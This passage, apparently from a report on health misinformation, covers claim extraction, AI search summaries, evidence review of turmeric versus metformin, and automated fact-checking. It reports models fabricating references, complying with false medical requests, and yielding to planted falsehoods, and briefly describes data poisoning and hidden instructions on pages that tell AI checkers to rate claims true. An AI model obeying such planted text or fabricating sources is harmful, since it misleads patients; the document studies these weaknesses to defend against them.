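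The team also tested the models on new material. When it trained them on earlier months and tested them on the next one, monthly scores ranged from about 0.5 to 0.8 and fell in the second half of 2022, around the election. When it trained them on material from Bolsonaro and tested them on the voters' videos, the best score was 0.71. That is encouraging because the speakers were different people, but the test had only 78 false claims. BERTimbau and PTT5 are also much older and smaller than current LLMs, which the team plans to try next.

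### What fact-checkers use

Full Fact's software monitors newspapers, broadcasts, online videos, social media and the UK Parliament. It labels each claim by type and speaker, scores how worthwhile it is to check, and shows fact-checkers the highest-scoring claims each morning. In early 2025, more than 40 organisations in 30 countries were using the software, and it processed about a third of a million sentences on a typical weekday. The International Fact-Checking Network reported that Full Fact was offering the tools to American newsrooms before the 2026 midterm elections.

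Full Fact and Google built a prototype called Raphael for health videos. The documentation, *Raphael health misinformation project*, describes how an LLM extracts health claims from a transcript and labels features such as whether a claim recommends an action. Each label adds or subtracts points, for a total between −435 and 310, and claims above 200 are "worth checking". Raphael stores every claim with the speaker's original sentence and its start and end times, so a fact-checker can compare the rewritten version with the recording. The turmeric script might score too low because its most dangerous recommendation is unspoken.

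Maldita.es is involved in a similar European project for short videos. Its *Prebunking at scale* (2025) describes a tool that monitors YouTube Shorts, TikTok and Instagram Reels and extracts claims from speech and on-screen text. The tool could therefore pick up numbers that appear only on screen, but it would still need to connect them with what the speaker says.

Fact-checkers report that these tools save time, but they publish few measurements. Full Fact's main example is a popular two-hour podcast in which the software found a passage of serious vaccine misinformation. Arabic-speaking fact-checkers from 25 organisations told Full Fact that monitoring had become faster and simpler, and they have published more than 200 articles about claims they found with the tools. Neither example shows how much time the software saved or how many false claims it missed. To measure that, some fact-checkers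 would have to watch whole videos while others used the software on the same videos.

The tools also can't show how common misinformation is, because fact-checkers choose claims that could harm people and some that Facebook and Instagram users have reported, as *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026) points out.

Full Fact uses software to find passages, but doesn't ask an LLM whether a claim is true. A fact-checker watches the matching part of the video before deciding whether to investigate. The fact-checker can hear a "not" that is missing from the transcript or notice sarcasm, and may see the speaker putting a box of metformin away in a drawer.

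## Finding health claims in web pages

The invented turmeric video sends viewers to a page selling capsules, so a fact-checker has to read that page too. The page is text, which avoids speech recognition errors. But it mixes product details with menus, adverts, customer reviews and links to other articles, so software has to group related text before it can extract any claims.

Suppose the seller also publishes an article headlined "Kitchen spice reverses diabetes", but the text describes a small study in mice. Many people will see only the headline, because search results and social media posts show it without the article. A checker should treat the headline as a separate claim and note whether the article supports it. Further down, a customer review reads "I threw away my metformin". The seller didn't write the review but chose to display it. The seller could also delete it as soon as a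 journalist asks, so the checker needs a dated copy of the page.

### From page to claims

The first step is to fetch the page. Browsers build many pages by running code after the first file arrives, so a program that downloads only that file may get an empty page. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) studied health answers in Google's AI search summaries. They tried up to six methods to fetch each page, including a full browser and the Internet Archive's saved copies, but still couldn't read 14.0% of the pages in ordinary search results.

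*Measuring Google AI Overviews* captured some weather pages hours or days after Google had summarised them. The forecasts had changed by then, so accurate summaries looked wrong. Health pages usually change more slowly, but a verdict on one should still give the date of the version the checker read.

Next, the software removes clutter such as menus. *Beyond a Single Extractor* (2026) describes how an older tool, jusText, divides a page into blocks and judges each by its length, its share of links and its number of common words such as "the" and "of". A long block of ordinary sentences is probably the article, and a short one full of links is probably a menu.

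Extracting the main text of a web page often removes details a checker needs. Agnoli and colleagues found that it stripped out most bylines, "Medically reviewed by" lines, update dates and disclaimers, so they kept a second copy of all the visible text. *PACE* (2026) describes a system that extracts such details, along with images and tables. It is trained on each publisher's own pages, so it suits a large news site better than a new supplement shop.

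The software then has to link each image to the text around it. A photograph of a slimmer woman means little without the heading above it and the caption below. The software also needs optical character recognition to read words inside a picture, and a transcript of any embedded video. Claim extraction then works much as it does for speech, except that the software should also record whether each claim came from the seller, a customer or an advertiser.

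### How well tools isolate the main text

*WCXB* (Foley, 2026) tested 13 tools on pages from 1,613 websites. The scores below are F1 scores, based on how many words each tool's output shared with the correct text.

| Page type | rs-trafilatura | MinerU-HTML | Trafilatura |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Page marketing a service | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| Forum | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
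| Grid of products | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| Single product | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.56 |

Foley developed rs-trafilatura and tuned it on these pages. It also led on 511 pages not used in its development, scoring 0.90 overall against Trafilatura's 0.84, so tuning doesn't explain its whole advantage. *AICC* (2025), which presents a text collection built with MinerU-HTML, reports that MinerU-HTML scored 0.82 on another set of pages and Trafilatura 0.64. On pages with tables, they scored 0.77 and 0.55. This gap matters for health because doses and trial results often appear in tables.

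Extracting text from sales pages is difficult. Shops often store product details in code that visitors don't see, or behind tabs. Marketing pages spread their text over 5 to 15 separate sections, so a tool that looks for one main block keeps only one of them. Some tools discard anything labelled as a comment, which ruins their output on forum pages and could also remove customer reviews.

On the turmeric page, losing the review would remove the most dangerous claim, and losing the disclaimer at the bottom would make the seller seem to promise more than they did. Neither F1 nor word error rate is good at revealing this problem, because losing one "not" barely changes either score. Product pages have a median of about 2,100 characters of main text, compared with 9,700 for articles, so a checker could keep all the visible text of a sales page and sort it afterwards without much extra work.

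### Rating the site instead of the claim

A quicker approach is to rate whole websites rather than individual claims. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* uses a list of 11,520 sites with credibility scores from 0 to 1, based on ratings by experts and the public. Reuters scores 1.000 and the New York Times 0.859. Looking up a score takes a fraction of a second, and a small number of ratings can cover many links, since the 100 most-cited sites received 57% of all links in the Google summaries the study collected.

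The other 43% of links went to more than 7,000 sites, most of which appeared only once. The list had scores for 60% of the links in the summaries and 49% of those on the first page of ordinary results. A new supplement shop is unlikely to have a score, but many official sites lack one too, so a missing score isn't a warning sign. The ratings also work badly for platforms, because Facebook's score of 0.407 applies equally to a hospital's page and a fake doctor's.

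A credible site can also publish a bad page. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets*, point out that Healthline, which has a high credibility rating, now includes AI-generated articles that may contain unreliable medical information. These articles aren't necessarily wrong, but Healthline earned its rating with earlier work, and readers may trust the new articles because of it. AI also makes it cheap to fill a new site with articles, and a new site has no record to rate.

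Checklists are one way to assess health web pages. The medical journal *JAMA* published a well-known one in 1997. Its criteria are whether a page names a qualified author, cites its sources, gives dates and discloses who paid for it. The HONcode, a set of criteria for certifying health websites, also includes whether a page aims to support the patient's relationship with a doctor, not replace it. Agnoli and colleagues wrote software to apply parts of both, and it agreed with human coders on 84% of judgments.

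These criteria test whether a page looks accountable, which a dishonest publisher can imitate. The Kilo network's article by "Alexandra Pierce, MD" would pass a rule that only requires a named author with a medical qualification, although Dr Pierce doesn't exist. Agnoli and colleagues also compared the medical quality of Google's summaries with the checklist scores of the pages they cited. The correlation was −0.05 for the *JAMA* criteria and 0.10 for the HONcode, so neither checklist was much use as a guide to the summaries' quality. This evidence is indirect because the researchers graded the summaries, not the pages.

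Site ratings are most useful for deciding which pages to check first, or for ranking more pages than anyone could read. They can't show whether a particular claim is true, such as the claim that turmeric can replace metformin. A fact-checker who relied on them would accept a false claim on a respected site and might distrust a true one on an unknown blog.

### How search results change decisions: the older research

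Search engines determine which of these pages people see. Most users look at only the first three to five results, according to research that Agnoli and colleagues cite, and Google's ranking system favours academic and government sites for health questions.

The best-known experiment on how search results affect health decisions predates AI summaries. Pogacar, Ghenai and colleagues (2017), in *The Positive and Negative Influence of Search Results on People’s Decisions*, asked 60 university students whether ten treatments worked. The correct answers came from Cochrane reviews, which combine the results of many studies. For eight of the treatments, each student saw a page of ten search results, of which either eight were correct or eight were wrong. For the other two, they answered without searching. The researchers classified a decision as harmful if it was the opposite of the truth, and "inconclusive"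 as incorrect but not harmful.

| Search results shown | Correct decisions | Harmful decisions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43% | 20% |
| Mostly wrong, first correct result in third place | 23% | 41% |
| Mostly wrong, correct result in first place | 23% | 35% |
| Mostly correct, first correct result in third place | 59% | 13% |
| Mostly correct, correct result in first place | 70% | 6% |

The students answered less accurately after seeing misleading results than without searching, even though every page included two correct results. One question was whether cinnamon helps diabetes, and the correct answer was no. Half of the students who answered without searching got it right, but none of those who saw mostly wrong results did. Only 38% of those who saw mostly correct results got it right, though each group had just 12 to 24 students, so the 38% figure could be due to chance.

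The students only imagined needing an answer, and they couldn't run a second search. The researchers struggled to find enough pages saying that certain treatments don't work, so some of the "correct" pages just listed side effects. This may help explain why about a third of decisions were still wrong when most of the results were right.

Pogacar and colleagues concluded that a search engine's score should fall when it returns a harmful page. Standard measures treated such a page as merely useless. The TREC Health Misinformation Track, part of a long-running series of contests for search technology, applied this idea. *University of Copenhagen Participation in TREC Health Misinformation Track 2020* (2021) describes the track's two tasks in 2020, which used news articles and questions about COVID-19. One task was to find every harmful page, meaning a relevant page with incorrect information.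 The other was to rank helpful pages, which were relevant, credible and correct, above the harmful ones.

The 2021 contest used this measure:

**score = compatibility with helpful pages − compatibility with harmful pages**

Compatibility measures how closely a system's ranking resembles a target ranking. The overall score is the system's compatibility with a ranking that puts the most helpful pages first, minus its compatibility with one that puts the most harmful pages first. *DS4DH at TREC Health Misinformation 2021* (2022) reports that one system scored 0.136 for helpful pages and 0.095 for harmful ones, or 0.041 overall. Another scored only 0.006 for helpful pages and −0.016 overall. The measure needs both scores because a system can return few harmful pages simply by finding hardly anything relevant, as this one did.

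### Health answers in Google's AI summaries

Since 2024, Google has placed AI-written summaries called AI Overviews, with links to sources, above many of its search results. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* cites a randomised experiment in which the summaries reduced clicks on ordinary results by 38%. In Pogacar's experiment, students who made harmful decisions had clicked on fewer results than the others, although this may be because careful people click more.

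In September 2026, Agnoli and colleagues sent Google 3,611 questions from HealthBench, a collection of realistic health conversations for which doctors wrote marking criteria. Google showed an AI-generated summary (an AI Overview) for 96% of them. An LLM graded the summaries, which earned 54% of the available points for accuracy and 22% for completeness. Most of the lost accuracy points were for omissions. HealthBench's criteria were written for longer chatbot answers, which probably lowered the completeness score.

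For 2,065 questions, doctors had named a specific inaccurate or harmful statement to avoid. More worryingly, the summary contained such a statement for 22% of these questions. For example, doctors wanted to avoid advice to check blood levels every two weeks for a drug that can become toxic within days. The summaries did better on emergencies, recommending care with suitable urgency for 94.9% of 413 questions but failing to do so for about 21.

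Agnoli and colleagues also checked whether the linked pages supported the summaries. Software judged that 47.1% of the statements with a readable source had support, but it was stricter than people. In a sample of 100 statements, it recognised 76.1% of those that people considered supported and 90.9% of those they considered unsupported. Correcting for these errors gives:

**(0.471 + 0.909 − 1) ÷ (0.761 + 0.909 − 1) = 0.567**

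The corrected figure of about 57% has a wide 95% interval, from 45% to 69%, because the sample was small. One unsupported statement was a summary's advice that a parent keep a child awake after a bump on the head, which none of the linked pages recommended.

*Measuring Google AI Overviews* gives a much better result for spring 2026, when 94.8% of health claims matched their sources. That study compared each claim with all the pages a summary cited, while Agnoli and colleagues used only the pages linked to that claim. It also collected only 74 health summaries and used popular searches, which are usually short, whereas the HealthBench questions averaged 44 words. Both results could be right if the pages cited for a simple question usually include the information somewhere, but the pages linked to a specific claim often don't.

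Better links wouldn't necessarily mean better advice. Agnoli and colleagues found no relationship between how well the sources supported a summary and how well it scored on the doctors' criteria. Summaries with no links scored about the same as the rest. Google's model may write partly from what it learned in training and find links afterwards, but the study couldn't test this. Someone who follows a link can check whether the page supports the statement, but still has to find out whether the page is right.

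Hu and colleagues ran 1,508 Google searches about pregnancy and baby care, and compared AI Overviews with featured snippets, an older feature that quotes a single web page. When both appeared, they were inconsistent with each other 33% of the time. Only 11% of the AI Overviews included any medical safeguard.

Gregory (2026), in *Google ditches some AI health summaries after experts' alarm*, reports that Google removed certain AI health summaries after the Guardian found misleading information about liver tests that could falsely reassure people with serious liver disease. According to IBTimes UK's *Google AI Health Overviews May Fail Patients When Medical Advice Matters Most*, slightly reworded searches could still produce summaries. Google maintained that its summaries are reliable. Menczer (2026), in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information*, argues that outsiders have little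 means of finding such cases systematically because harm from AI advice leaves no record outside the platform.

### Does Google cite YouTube more than medical sites?

The figures behind this claim come from *Health-related AI Overviews turn to YouTube 2–3x more than trusted medical sites* (Deda, 2026), published by SE Ranking, which sells tools for tracking websites' visibility in search. The company ran 50,807 health searches in German in December 2025 and counted 465,823 links in the AI Overviews.

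| Site | Share of links |
|---|---|
| YouTube | 4.43% |
| NDR, a public broadcaster | 3.04% |
| MSD Manuals, a medical reference | 2.08% |
| NetDoktor, a consumer health site | 1.61% |

YouTube received more links than any single medical site, about 2.7 times as many as NetDoktor. (Deda gives 3.5 times, which doesn't match the counts.) But 34.45% of all links went to sources Deda classed as more reliable, such as hospitals, health insurers and medical charities. Together these sources received almost eight times as many links as YouTube.

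Deda also reports that government and academic sources received only about 1% of the links. That total seems to leave out Germany's official health information portal, which received about 1.25% by Deda's other figures. The result doesn't hold for English. In Agnoli's study, sites belonging to the US National Institutes of Health alone made up 12.5% of the readable, non-video pages that the summaries cited.

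YouTube links don't necessarily lead to bad advice. Of the 25 videos that the German summaries cited most, 24 came from hospitals, clinics and other medical channels. But these 25 account for less than 1% of the YouTube links, and less-cited videos may well be worse.

YouTube also leads outside health and outside Germany. It was the most-cited site in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, with 5.49% of links across all subjects. Goodwin (2026), in *Google AI cites social media 52% more, ChatGPT 44% less*, reports that YouTube also came first in a November 2026 study by the marketing software company Semrush, and that TikTok gained ground on all four AI platforms in the study. Schwartz (2026), in *Google Explains How Links Are Selected & Shown In AI Overviews*, reports that Google published a document that month about how it selects the links in AI Overviews.

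Both studies that compared summaries with their sources left out YouTube. Agnoli and colleagues excluded videos because videos have no page text to analyse. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* excluded YouTube and social media platforms because they often require a login and block automated visitors. So neither study can show how faithfully Google's summaries reflect the videos they cite, or whether any of those videos feature fake doctors. To find out, researchers would have to transcribe the videos and check the claims in both the videos and the summaries.

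## Checking a claim against medical evidence

A health claim can link to a source and still be false, so someone has to compare the claim with medical research. The invented turmeric script is a good example because its main claim is a stronger version of one that trials partly support. The extracted claim is that half a teaspoon of turmeric lowers blood sugar in type 2 diabetes as much as metformin does.

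### Restating the claim as a research question

Medical reviewers divide a question into population, treatment, comparison and outcome. Each part tells a fact-checker which studies count as evidence.

| Part | In the claim | What the checker looks for |
|---|---|---|
| Population | People with type 2 diabetes | Adults with type 2 diabetes, not type 1 |
| Treatment | Half a teaspoon of turmeric | About 1.5 grams of powder a day, for months |
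| Comparison | Metformin | A group taking metformin and no turmeric |
| Outcome | "Works as well" | An equal fall in HbA1c |

HbA1c is the percentage of haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, that has sugar attached to it. It reflects average blood sugar over about three months, so the turmeric video's on-screen text, "11.2 → 5.4 in 14 days", can't plausibly refer to HbA1c. The numbers could be two ordinary blood sugar readings, but those change from day to day, so a single pair is very weak evidence.

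The comparison is the easiest part of a claim to overlook. A search for "turmeric blood sugar" finds dozens of trials, but nearly all of them compare turmeric with a placebo. They can show whether turmeric has any effect on blood sugar, but not whether it works as well as metformin.

### What the trials found

Checkers usually start with treatment guidelines and systematic reviews, which gather all the trials that meet set criteria, because a single trial can easily mislead. For example, trials of curcumin, turmeric's best-known active compound, have had different results, so a sceptic and a seller could each cite a genuine one. *The effect of curcumin supplementation on anthropometric indices, insulin resistance* describes a trial of 53 people in which curcumin lowered fasting blood sugar but not HbA1c. *The Use of Curcumin to Target Oxidative Stress and Inflammation* summarises a trial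 of 272 people in which it lowered both over 12 months.

*Curcumin/Turmeric Supplementation on Glycemic Control* (Bahari, Shahraki Jazinaki and colleagues, 2026) combined 34 randomised trials in people with type 2 diabetes or prediabetes. On average, the supplements lowered HbA1c by 0.32 percentage points more than the control treatments (95% interval 0.21–0.43). Among people with type 2 diabetes, the reduction was 0.38 points (0.24–0.52). The researchers rated the certainty of this evidence as low because the results differed between trials far more than chance would explain.

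Most of these trials tested curcumin or concentrated extracts, often in forms designed to help the body absorb them, rather than kitchen turmeric. Turmeric powder is about 3% curcumin, so half a teaspoon contains around 50 milligrams, whereas many of the trials gave 500 to 1,500 milligrams a day. Five trials used turmeric itself, in doses of up to 2.1 grams, but Bahari and colleagues judged four of them to have a high risk of bias.

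None of the 34 trials compared turmeric alone with metformin. A checker could mistake one four-week trial of 60 men for that comparison, because the review's text describes its control group as taking metformin. But according to the review's table of studies, the other group took turmeric and metformin together. The trial can therefore show whether turmeric adds anything to metformin, but not whether turmeric can replace it.

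Without a direct comparison, a checker can compare each treatment's advantage over a control group. *Comparison of Glucose Lowering Effect of Metformin and Acarbose* pools 20 studies in which metformin lowered HbA1c by 1.05 percentage points more than a placebo (0.74–1.36). Using the turmeric figure for type 2 diabetes:

**1.05 − 0.38 = 0.67 percentage points in metformin's favour**

Combining the two margins of error gives an interval of about 0.33 to 1.01. The real uncertainty is greater because the two sets of trials involved different patients. Some people in the turmeric trials were already taking diabetes drugs, which left less room for improvement. But these differences would have to account for the whole gap for the claim to be right.

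The claim may have come from animal research. *Influence of Certain Natural Bioactive Compounds on Glycemic Control* describes an experiment in which curcumin worked about as well as metformin in rats, lowering their fasting blood sugar by 35–40%. That was a reason to run trials in people, which have since found a much smaller effect.

### Why "may lower blood sugar" doesn't mean "replaces the drug"

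If a patient whose HbA1c is 7.0% on metformin stops taking it and loses the average benefit, her HbA1c will rise to about 8.05%. If turmeric then gives her its full average benefit, her HbA1c will fall to about 7.7%, which is still about 0.7 points worse than it was on metformin. Individual patients vary, but this is the average result of the swap the video suggests.

The difference matters for her health. Bahari and colleagues cite research that linked each one-point fall in HbA1c to a 37% lower risk of damage to small blood vessels, such as those in the eyes and kidneys. They suggest curcumin as an addition to conventional treatment "rather than a replacement." Metformin is still the first-line drug for type 2 diabetes worldwide, according to *Non‐Linear Dose–Response Relationship for Metformin in Japanese Patients With Type 2 Diabetes*.

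### Choosing a verdict

Small changes in wording lead to different verdicts on the same evidence.

| Claim | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Turmeric or curcumin supplements may slightly lower HbA1c in type 2 diabetes | Supported, with low certainty | There is a small average effect, but the trials disagree |
| Half a teaspoon of kitchen turmeric a day lowers HbA1c | Not enough evidence | Few trials used the powder, and most of those were weak |
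| Turmeric lowers blood sugar as much as metformin | Refuted, by indirect evidence | Metformin's average effect is nearly three times as large |
| "Trials show turmeric lowers blood sugar", said while putting metformin away in a drawer | Misleading | The words are defensible, but the implied advice is not |

The third verdict is open to argument, but "refuted" is the better choice because the speaker claims that the two are equal and the best available evidence points clearly against this. A strict checker would choose "not enough evidence" because no trial has compared the two directly, but that verdict could sound to a patient like "it might be true, so why not try it?" The checker should state in the published verdict that the comparison is indirect.

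Some claims hold only for certain patients. In Bahari's review, the supplements had no clear effect on fasting blood sugar in people with prediabetes. They also had almost no effect on HbA1c in people of normal weight, although that result comes from only three comparisons. The review excluded people with type 1 diabetes, who depend on insulin, so the "supported" verdict in the table does not cover them.

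Verdicts also need a date. Six of the 34 trials appeared in 2025, so a checker working in 2024 would have had less evidence. When evidence is thin, the right verdict is that the answer is not yet known.

Reviews can also disagree, or seem to agree because they report similar numbers in different units. *Clinical Potential of Curcuma longa Linn. as Nutraceutical/Dietary Supplement for Metabolic Syndrome* reports no clear effect on fasting blood sugar in people with diabetes. It puts the fall in HbA1c at 0.33 standard deviations, a measure of how much patients differ from one another, while Bahari's review puts it at 0.32 percentage points. Both reviews found a small benefit, but the numbers are similar only by coincidence.

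### How software checks a claim

Automated systems follow a shorter version of the same procedure. One program searches for evidence, and a language model then reads the results and chooses a verdict. *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026) describes a simple system that gives the model the five most relevant sentences and tells it to use nothing else and to watch for numbers, units and comparisons. The model answers "Support", "Contradict" or "Not Enough Evidence". *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) adds a verdict for conflicting evidence and allows "supports" only when there is evidence for the whole claim. Under that rule, a study showing that turmeric lowers blood sugar couldn't support the comparison with metformin.

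For years, researchers tested such systems on collections of claims that people had already checked. SciFact (2020) consists of claims about scientific papers, PUBHEALTH (2020) draws on health news and fact-checks, and HealthFC came later. These collections are now dated because newer models may have seen the answers in training and the medical evidence behind some answers may have changed. Researchers can still use them to compare systems on the same claims.

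*When Retrieval Helps and Distracts* (Deka and Singh, August 2026) tested systems on 1,752 claims from SciFact, PUBHEALTH, HealthFC and two similar collections. The systems had to decide whether medical evidence supported, contradicted or did not address each claim. Some searched PubMed, the main index of medical papers, while others saw only the claim. The table shows the best system of each kind. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the three verdicts.

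| System | What it saw | Accuracy | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioBERT, a small model that gives only a verdict | Claim | 60.4% | 0.56 |
| Gemma 4 31B, with extra training on these collections | Claim | 53.8% | 0.48 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Claim | 48.3% | 0.45 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Claim and PubMed abstracts | 46.1% | 0.43 |

Always answering "supported" would have been correct for 48.6% of the claims, slightly more than Qwen3.5-27B got right. But its macro F1 would have been only about 0.22, so the models' answers were better than guesses. Anyone can download these models, and the strongest commercial models would probably do better.

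BioBERT ranked first even though it was given no evidence. It can only have learned which subjects and wordings tend to go with each verdict, much as a person might distrust any sentence containing "miracle cure". That helps little with a new claim and gives a fact-checker nothing to verify.

The main difficulty was finding the right evidence. Deka and Singh also tested language models that gave only a verdict. The models' average macro F1 was 0.33 with the claim alone and 0.34 with PubMed abstracts, but 0.65 with the evidence that came with each collection. When the paper behind a claim was known, the search put that paper in the top ten results only 22% of the time. An abstract on roughly the right subject can make a wrong answer look well researched. PubMed abstracts helped with the scientific claims in SciFact but made results slightly worse on PUBHEALTH, where a checker often needs a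 news report or official guidance.

### A right verdict with the wrong source

A system that calls the metformin claim "refuted" and cites the rat experiment has reached the right verdict, but its source supports the claim. The answer counts as a success in accuracy scores, even though a reader who follows the link will be confused or, worse, persuaded that the claim is true.

*Verifiable by Construction* (2026) sets out a stricter test for clinical answers, in which a second model compares each claim with only the guideline passage quoted for it. The model rates the passage as fully supporting, partly supporting, failing to support or contradicting the claim, and chooses the less favorable rating when the rating is unclear. It also flags claims that exaggerate the passage or add to it. "Turmeric greatly lowers blood sugar" would exaggerate Bahari's finding, while "turmeric can replace metformin"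 would add something the trials never tested.

Deka and Singh had two biotechnology students rate 100 answers from their systems. The students agreed on whether the verdict was right in 69 cases, but judged it right in only 13 of those. They agreed about the evidence in 56 cases and found it at least partly supported in 11. These results are far worse than the accuracy scores above, perhaps because the students applied a different standard or because the sample included weaker systems. The students often disagreed, so the exact percentages don't mean much.

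Some citations refer to papers that don't exist. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) follows earlier work by the same team, which flagged thousands of suspected fabricated references in published medical papers. In one paper on urinary surgery, 18 of the 30 references were fabricated. Software can easily check whether a paper exists. It can also prevent fabricated citations. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, ordinary code adds the citations from a stored list, and the language model writes only the explanation. Neither step shows that a real paper supports the claim.

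### Models that trust official-looking text

Even a genuine source can contain mistakes. At one point Bahari's review gives the highest daily dose as "2100 g", more than two kilograms of turmeric, although its table correctly uses milligrams. A person would notice this error, but a language model might repeat it, especially if the text looks authoritative.

In February 2026, Mahmud Omar and colleagues published a large test of this weakness in *The Lancet Digital Health*. They gave language models three kinds of material containing false medical claims. The first was real hospital discharge notes, to each of which doctors had added one false recommendation, such as drinking cold milk to soothe bleeding from an inflamed gullet. The second was health myths from Reddit, and the third was 300 short cases written by doctors. Dennstädt, in *Medical False Statements*, reports that the study covered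 20 models and more than 3.4 million queries. (Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*, from the researchers' own institution, gives nine models and more than a million prompts.)

Dennstädt reports that, with neutral prompts, the models accepted the false claim in 46.1% of the discharge notes and 8.9% of the Reddit posts. The overall rate was about 32%, according to Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026). GPT-4o did best, accepting 10.6% of the false claims, while some models, including the small Gemma-3-4b-it, accepted more than 60%. Several models with special medical training did worse than general ones. The models were more likely to accept a claim when the prompt added that a senior clinician had confirmed it, and less likely when it added that many people believed it.

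Omar's team concluded that the way a claim is written affects these models' responses more than whether it is true. The comparison between notes and Reddit posts is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because the two contained different claims. The Reddit posts contained well-known internet myths, which have been debunked many times, often in text that the models trained on. Few people have needed to debunk claims like the one in the notes, which recommended cold milk as a treatment for a bleeding esophagus.

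A later test, *MedMisBench* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, June 2026), deals with this problem better and uses newer models. It gave the models 10,932 multiple-choice medical questions, then asked them again with one false statement added in support of a wrong answer. The test randomly attributed each statement to a medical authority, a patient or nobody in particular. On average, the models abandoned 51.5% of the answers they had originally got right. The rate was 69.5% for statements from an authority, 65.2% for unattributed ones and 18.5% for those from a patient. Citing an authority therefore had little more effect than citing no source, but attributing the statement to a patient made the models much less likely to abandon a correct answer.

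Asking the models to reason for longer before answering didn't reliably help.

| Model | Right answers lost, less reasoning | Right answers lost, more reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 39.6% | 36.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42.6% | 39.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61.7% | 65.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 37.5% | 54.0% |

The study also covered Gemma 4 26B, Qwen3.6-27B and the medical model MedGemma 27B. Its test differed from the Lancet one, so we can't compare the two sets of rates to judge whether models have improved. The models also weren't asked to check a claim, and being asked might have made them more careful. Warning three of the models that the added text could be false reduced the losses by only 10 to 14 percentage points.

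Giving the models more evidence helped more than warning them did. When they saw a true statement supporting the right answer and false statements supporting all the others, they lost 18.7% of their right answers instead of 51.5%. On a set of especially hard questions, web search cut Gemini 3.1 Pro's losses from 81.5% to 16.1%, although Flash-Lite with search still lost 40.7%. An automated fact-checker should therefore compare several independent sources, because a single well-written sales page could mislead it.

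### Planted medical falsehoods

Searching the web helps to check a claim only if accurate information about it is online. In early 2024, Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented an eye condition called bixonimania, supposedly caused by blue light from screens. Her team described it in two blog posts and two preprints, which are papers not yet peer-reviewed. By April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot was calling bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition" and Google's Gemini was explaining its cause, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*.

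The team had made the hoax obvious to anyone who read the papers. The lead author's name translates as "the Lying Loser", the acknowledgements thank colleagues on the Starship Enterprise, and one paper states that it is entirely made up. But other researchers cited the work, and a peer-reviewed article described bixonimania as an emerging condition. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström said that this made chatbots treat it as more credible. A fact-checking system could then have cited a real journal article as evidence that the disease exists.

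The case is somewhat less alarming because some of the answers came from asking about bixonimania by name, when almost nothing else online mentioned it. When Osmanovic Thunström described only the symptoms, the chatbots first suggested real conditions such as conjunctivitis and allergies. Planting a falsehood about metformin would be harder because there are thousands of genuine papers about the drug.

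Osmanovic Thunström designed the experiment to show how text from the web ends up in training data. The first answers appeared within a few months, so some may have come from live web search rather than training data. A search engine can drop a bad page in a day, but a falsehood learned in training may last until the next model. NYU Langone describes an experiment in which replacing 0.001% of a model's training data with medical misinformation significantly increased the risk of harmful answers.

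People can also plant instructions instead of facts, for example by hiding a line on a sales page that tells AI systems to rate the page's claims as true. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* guards against this by telling the model to treat all claims and evidence as untrusted text and never obey instructions in them.

### Can people check all of this?

Fact-checkers who use AI to find claims, such as those at Full Fact, still leave the verdict to a person. The results above support that policy. Software often misses the decisive paper and can attach a convincing citation to the wrong answer. *When Helpfulness Backfires* reports that models can also comply with a false medical request even when they have the knowledge to reject it. Deka and Singh want qualified people to review any such system's output before anyone uses it for health decisions.

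One objection is that there is far too much to check. Full Fact's software processes a third of a million sentences on a typical weekday. If one in 1,000 contains a health claim worth investigating, and each claim takes two hours to check, that would be about 670 hours of work a day, enough to occupy more than 80 full-time staff. Both figures are guesses, and two hours is quick for a question like the turmeric one, but few fact-checking organisations have anything like that many staff.

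But much of this work would be repetitive. When software matches a new video to a claim that someone has already checked, a person only needs to confirm that the dose, disease and comparison are the same. People could then spend their time on new claims and on any claim that might lead someone to stop a treatment. Software could collect the trials for these claims and flag disagreements. *When Helpfulness Backfires* also calls for oversight that combines people with automated checks.

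Reviewers also need time to open the sources. The journal article that cited the bixonimania preprint passed peer review, although anyone who opened the preprint could have read that the whole paper was made up.

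## Software that judges the video itself

Fact-checkers can't watch every health video, so researchers have built software that analyzes whole videos. Some programs estimate whether a video is misleading, and others estimate whether it is synthetic. Both misleading and accurate videos can be real or synthetic.

| | Real recording | Synthetic video |
|---|---|---|
| **Misleading** | Someone films themselves promoting lime juice as a cure for kidney stones | "Dr. Isabela Navarro", an invented doctor, claims that honey raises testosterone |
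| **Sound** | A hospital urologist explains how to prevent kidney stones | A surgeon's AI double answers patients' questions after an operation, with the surgeon's consent |

The Mayo Clinic in Florida tested the surgeon's avatar on 30 plastic surgery patients in 2025, as *Artificial Intelligence Physician Avatars for Patient Education* reports. The team made it from photographs and 15 seconds of the surgeon's voice. Patients asked about pain, surgical drains and other concerns, and software matched each question to one of ten topics with a prepared answer. The avatar could give only answers the surgical team had approved. It responded correctly to 297 of 300 questions, and all 30 patients found it trustworthy.

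These patients already knew the surgeon and received $100 each. The researchers told all of them that the avatar was synthetic and suggest that this openness increased trust, but they had no uninformed group for comparison.

A perfect deepfake detector would flag this avatar and pass the lime juice video. Both results would be correct, but neither would show whether the advice is good. The word "fake" adds to the confusion, because researchers who study news videos use it for false content and those who study deepfakes use it for AI-made footage. Below, "false" describes the content and "AI-made" the footage.

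### How a classifier turns a video into numbers

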